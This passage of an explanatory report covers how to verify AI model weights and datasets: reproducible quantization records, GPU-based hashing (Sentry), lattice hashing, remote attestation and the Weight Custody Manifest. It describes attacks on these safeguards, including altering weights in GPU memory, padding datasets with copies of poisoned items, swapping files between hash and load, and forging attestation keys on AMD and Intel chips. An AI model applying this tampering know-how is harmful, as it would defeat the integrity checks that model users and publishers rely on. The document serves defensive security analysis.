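      "externalParameters": {
        "program": "llama.cpp b10603",
        "compiler": "clang on ARM",
        "contraction": "off",
        "recipe": "the precision of each tensor"
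      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "full-precision weights", "digest": { "sha256": "83f1c6a9..." } },
        { "name": "calibration file", "digest": { "sha256": "1be940d7..." } },
        { "name": "tokenizer, settings and chat template", "digest": { "sha256": "f60a27c3..." } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log. The insurer could look up the file's digest there without rebuilding anything. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose a false record, provided that honest rebuilds always agree. Existing standards only partly support this. Sharif's draft covers the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, but neither it nor the CycloneDX format for AI-BOMs requires the calibration file.

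Most of this would be a small burden for publishers. The compiler flag has no measurable effect on quality, the program version and build settings fit in a few lines, and the recipe is already in the file's header. Calibration files are small. The one tobchef published in *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Q5_K_M-GGUF* is 4.54 MB, less than a thousandth the size of the 5.44 GB model beside it.

The full-precision weights are the largest item, at about 15 GB for a model of that size, but more than half of the repositories in the census already include them. Publishers who calibrated with private text might hesitate to release the importance values, though these are statistics about the model's weights and not the text itself.

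The rebuilders would do most of the continuing work, since they would have to download the source weights and repeat the conversion for every new file. The open-source tool ggufpacker already automates part of this. It packages a conversion's inputs, repeats the conversion on several machines and publishes the results. It can't do this for most 4-bit files made before the compiler fix, so the files already in use would need replacing.

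The method may also fail for GPTQ and AWQ, two popular ways to quantize models on graphics processors. Liu and Tsai didn't test either, and suggest that publishers might have to rely on hardware that attests which program ran on which inputs.

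## Checking weights in GPU memory and binding them to approved hardware

A signature check at download can't detect later changes to a model's files, and an attacker may not need to change those files. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) showed in *Hands Off* that a malicious software library could alter a small model's weights in graphics processor (GPU) memory while the file on disk stayed the same.

If a cluster checks the model when launching it, such changes go unnoticed for less time. Checking before every use would shorten that time further, but each check means reading and hashing all the weights again.

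### Seven minutes for 140 GB

*Sentry*, by Gan and Ghodsi of Purdue University, reports that an ordinary processor (CPU) took up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6 GB language model, depending on the hash function. That is about 0.33 GB per second. At the same speed, checking a 140 GB model would take

140 GB ÷ 0.33 GB/s ≈ 420 seconds,

or seven minutes. The insurer would wait that long whenever it restarted its chatbot or started another copy to handle a busy morning.

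This is a slow case. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, estimates that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256. That is 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, or 50 to 100 seconds for the 140 GB model. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, which probably explains much of the difference. A delay of a minute or so hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks, but it is significant for a job that lasts only a few minutes.

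### Hashing on the graphics processor

Sentry hashes the weights on the GPU as they arrive in its memory, so the check covers the copy that the model will use. This also suits systems that load weights from storage straight into GPU memory, because a CPU check would force them to send the data through the CPU first.

Gan and Ghodsi consider an attacker who alters a model on its way to or from a hub, takes over the hub, or changes files on the user's disk. They assume the machines that sign and verify are secure. Sentry therefore isn't designed to stop malicious code already running on the user's machine from editing the weights after the check. A second check could reveal the edit, but the code might interfere with that check.

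SHA-256 works sequentially, so it would leave most of a GPU's thousands of cores idle. Sentry instead uses a hash tree (also called a Merkle tree), like the one in Sigstore's log. Ordinary hashing takes eight sequential steps for eight blocks of data, while a tree takes four, because the GPU can compute eight digests at once, then combine them into four, two and finally one. With Sentry's usual block size of 8,192 bytes, a 140 GB model has about 17 million blocks and needs 25 rounds of combining.

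The tree's final digest differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest, so the publisher has to sign it separately. The final digest covers only the weights, so the insurer would still have to check the chat template and tokenizer in the usual way.

Sentry can also produce a digest for each layer of a model. If the company that fine-tuned the claims model had retrained only the last few layers, anyone could confirm that the other layers still matched the laboratory's signed digests. Layer digests require more hashing time and a longer signed record. For an image model with 932 layers, the record grows from 558 bytes to about 295 kilobytes, only 0.11% of the model's size. Layer digests wouldn't connect the insurer's 4-bit file to the original.

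### Adding digests together

Training programs shuffle their data, and one batch may contain items from several providers. A tree would give a different digest for each order. For datasets, Sentry uses lattice hashing, which turns each item into a row of numbers and adds the rows together.

In a toy version, each digest has two digits, and the sum keeps only the last digit in each position. Suppose three images have the digests A = (7, 2), B = (5, 9) and C = (4, 4). In any order, they add up to (16, 15), which becomes (6, 5). If the publisher deletes image B, it subtracts (5, 9) from the total and gets (1, −4), which wraps round to (1, 6). This is also the sum of A and C, so the publisher doesn't have to hash the remaining images again. The real version adds rows of 32 numbers, each 16 bits long.

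Sentry keeps a separate running total for each provider as the data passes through the GPU. After the last batch, it compares each total with the one the provider signed. By then the model may already have trained on the whole dataset once, so the developer would have to discard that work if the check failed. Sentry can also store a digest for every item, which could help the developer find the altered one. These digests increased the size of the two test datasets by 5% to 6.5%.

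With plain addition, an attacker could insert the right number of copies of a poisoned item without changing the total. In the toy version, ten copies of any item add up to (0, 0). With 16-bit numbers, it takes 65,536 copies. A publisher can prevent this by also signing the number of items. When Sentry applies lattice hashing to a model, it hashes each block together with its position, so repeated blocks have different digests.

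### What the speedups compare

Gan and Ghodsi ran Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory. They compared it with a baseline of Sigstore's ordinary hashing method on an AMD Ryzen Threadripper PRO 5995WX, a 64-core CPU.

| Task | Speedup over the CPU baseline |
|---|---|
| Hashing GPT2-XL (8.6 GB) with SHA-3 | 269 times |
| Hashing models with SHA-256 | 1.1 to 30 times, depending on the model and method |
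| Authenticating a dataset | up to 180 times |
| Complete data pipeline for small images (CIFAR10) | up to 27 times |
| Complete data pipeline for text (HellaSwag) | up to 10 times |

The 269-fold speedup applies to SHA-3. With SHA-256, the OMS tool's default, the speedup was at most 30-fold on this GPU, though it reached 52-fold on an NVIDIA A100, which is made for data centres. The baseline also hashed the data sequentially, so most of the CPU's 64 cores were probably idle. Splitting the work among them, as the OMS tool can, would have narrowed the gap.

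For datasets, the figure of 180 covers only the authentication step. The pipeline also has to load and prepare the data, and loading alone can take up to 84% of the total time.

If the 269-fold speedup held for the 140 GB model, the check would take less than two seconds instead of seven minutes. Nobody has shown that it would, since the largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and a 140 GB model would need at least three of these GPUs. But a much slower check would still be practical, because loading the weights also takes time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* gives 32 GB per second as the rate for a fast connection between CPU and GPU, and at that rate the weights would take more than four seconds to reach the GPU.

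### Built, reported and proposed

The Intel Labs researchers, Spoczynski and Melara, also want to hash models on the GPU. They point out that Sentry provides no proof that the GPU performed the check honestly, and they want the hardware to sign such a proof. Their paper mixes finished work with plans:

| Claim in the Intel paper | Status |
|---|---|
| SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel GPUs, with a connection to PyTorch | built |
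| Checking a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes | reported as a result, but only in round terms |
| A GPU could check a terabyte in seconds | theoretical, based on the speed of GPU memory |
| The hardware signs proof that nobody interfered with the check | proposed, and dependent on a future Intel feature called TDX Connect |

Sentry's speedups are easier to assess because they refer to particular models, hash functions and hardware.

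The Intel paper's sample PyTorch code also has a flaw. It reads the model file and hashes the contents on the GPU, then opens the file again to load the model. An attacker who swapped the file between the two reads could get altered weights past the check. The program should load the same bytes it hashed.

### How a chip vouches for software

A signed proof of the kind Intel proposes depends on a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a computer that Atlas uses to record training. Through a process called remote attestation, someone elsewhere can check what software is running inside. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how this works on AMD's server processors, which can protect a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares the physical one with others):

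1. **Measurement.** When the virtual machine starts, a small security processor inside the chip computes a digest of its initial memory.
2. **Signed report.** The virtual machine requests a report. The security processor signs the measurement, the machine's configuration and the version of the chip's own firmware, usually with a key unique to that chip.
3. **Verification.** The remote party checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at AMD's root key. It also compares the measurement with the value it expects.
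4. **Key release.** If everything matches, the remote party sends the virtual machine a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model.

Intel's version is called TDX, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can also produce signed reports.

The measurement in step 1 covers only the initial memory, so it doesn't include weights that the serving program loads later. The program has to hash those weights itself and add the digest to a signed record. A verifier can rely on that digest only if the measured program computes it correctly.

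Companies already sell services based on this technology. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the AI company Cohere uses the technology to keep customers' prompts hidden from itself and the cloud provider. Without this protection, a prompt sits unencrypted in memory while the model processes it, even if the customer encrypted it on disk and in transit.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

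OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 to protect models, whereas Cohere's service protects customers' data. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the manifest lets a model's developer control where customers can decrypt the weights. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said it "protects the model from the customer".

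The company that fine-tuned the claims model might want the insurer to run it without being able to copy it. With the manifest, this would work as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights and chooses a custodian to look after the key. Both sign a manifest that identifies the weights, lists the measurements of approved serving programs and specifies what evidence the hardware must provide.
2. When the insurer's server starts, its serving program contacts the custodian's key broker, which replies with a challenge that works only once.
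3. The program creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs evidence that ties together the program's measurement, the challenge and the temporary public key.
4. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them and that the evidence is fresh, and looks for the measurement in the manifest.
5. If every check succeeds, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it. Someone who copied the program's evidence and sent it to the broker would receive a key they couldn't use.

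The serving program must renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and erase the key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique warns that the Python code alone can't establish that the key is gone from memory.

The manifest can also refer to an OMS signature, which would connect the encrypted weights to a publisher. But withholding a key is useful only for confidential weights, and anyone can download the laboratory's original model from a public hub.

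Siddique demonstrated the decision in step 4 with the public example. The broker released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. But the example runs as ordinary software, with synthetic evidence instead of a chip's report and a placeholder for the key, and it loads no model. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they also use made-up root certificates and don't verify GPU signatures.

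OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had separately run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud providers. Outsiders can confirm that the software follows its rules, but the evidence that it works with real chips comes from OPAQUE.

### What attestation adds

Unlike a model signature, an attestation can show which program ran and, if that program records digests, which inputs it used. In a dispute over an insurance claim, such a record could show which weights and chat template produced a chatbot's answer, but not whether the answer was right.

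In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, an open specification for hardware-attested records of AI workloads. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and OPAQUE support the specification. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) proposes similar evidence for scientific results, so that readers could check, without repeating the work, that a result came from the stated code.

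The verifier needs correct reference values, so someone has to measure each approved program and update those values after every software change. Siddique stresses that an approved measurement doesn't show that the software is safe. If an approved program has a function that exports the weights, it will still have that function inside the protected environment.

Cohere plans to publish its full serving code so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak data. The auditors will also need a way to confirm that the published code produces the measurement in the chip's report, because otherwise Cohere could run a different program from the one they approved.

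Verifiers also depend on the chip maker. Anyone who obtains a key covered by the maker's certificates can sign a false report that the broker can't distinguish from a real one.

### Forged reports

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash function when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. An attacker could load malicious microcode on machines that relied on AMD's protected environment.

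Shen and Qin attacked the keys that sign the reports. AMD designed these keys so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't let anyone forge reports from newer firmware. Each chip contains a secret root value, r, and in simplified form, firmware version v receives

s = H^(255−v)(r),

which means that the chip hashes r a total of 255 − v times. Someone who steals the value for version 4 can hash it once more to get the value for version 3, but can't reverse the hash function to get the value for version 5. Anyone who knows r itself can calculate them all.

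Shen and Qin extracted r from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. They needed full control of the host computer and the ability to replace its firmware, but this kind of protection is supposed to withstand an attacker with both. They could then forge a report that appeared to come from fully updated firmware. AMD acknowledged the first part of the attack after they reported it in January 2026, and issued a security brief. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with this form of protection. A broker could exclude such forgeries by refusing reports from those chips.

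A different attack affects newer hardware but requires physical access. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) connected a device to a server's memory and observed the encrypted data passing through it. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts. The processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover secret keys.

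Researchers obtained the keys used to produce attestation reports on Intel machines, even though those machines had Intel's "UpToDate" status. They also used a report from a different computer to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI programs without protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* suggests supporting both Intel and AMD, so that a compromise of one company's supply chain wouldn't invalidate reports from the other's chips. This would help against a flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors, but less against TEE.fail, which affects both companies' chips.

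SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations for physical attacks of this type. Intel says in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remain outside what its protections cover. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel told them a microcode update couldn't change the memory encryption in current processors.

This position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company and trusts it to keep intruders out of the building. It is a serious problem for the Weight Custody Manifest, which is meant to protect weights on infrastructure that the customer controls. If the insurer kept the server in its own building, a dishonest employee could attach such a device, forge the evidence and receive the model's key, even though the broker had followed every step correctly.

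Chuang and colleagues describe two defences that some services are adopting. One checks that a processor is in a secure data centre, and the other releases secrets only to individual processors on an approved list. The company that made the claims model could use either, but it would have to trust whoever guards the building.
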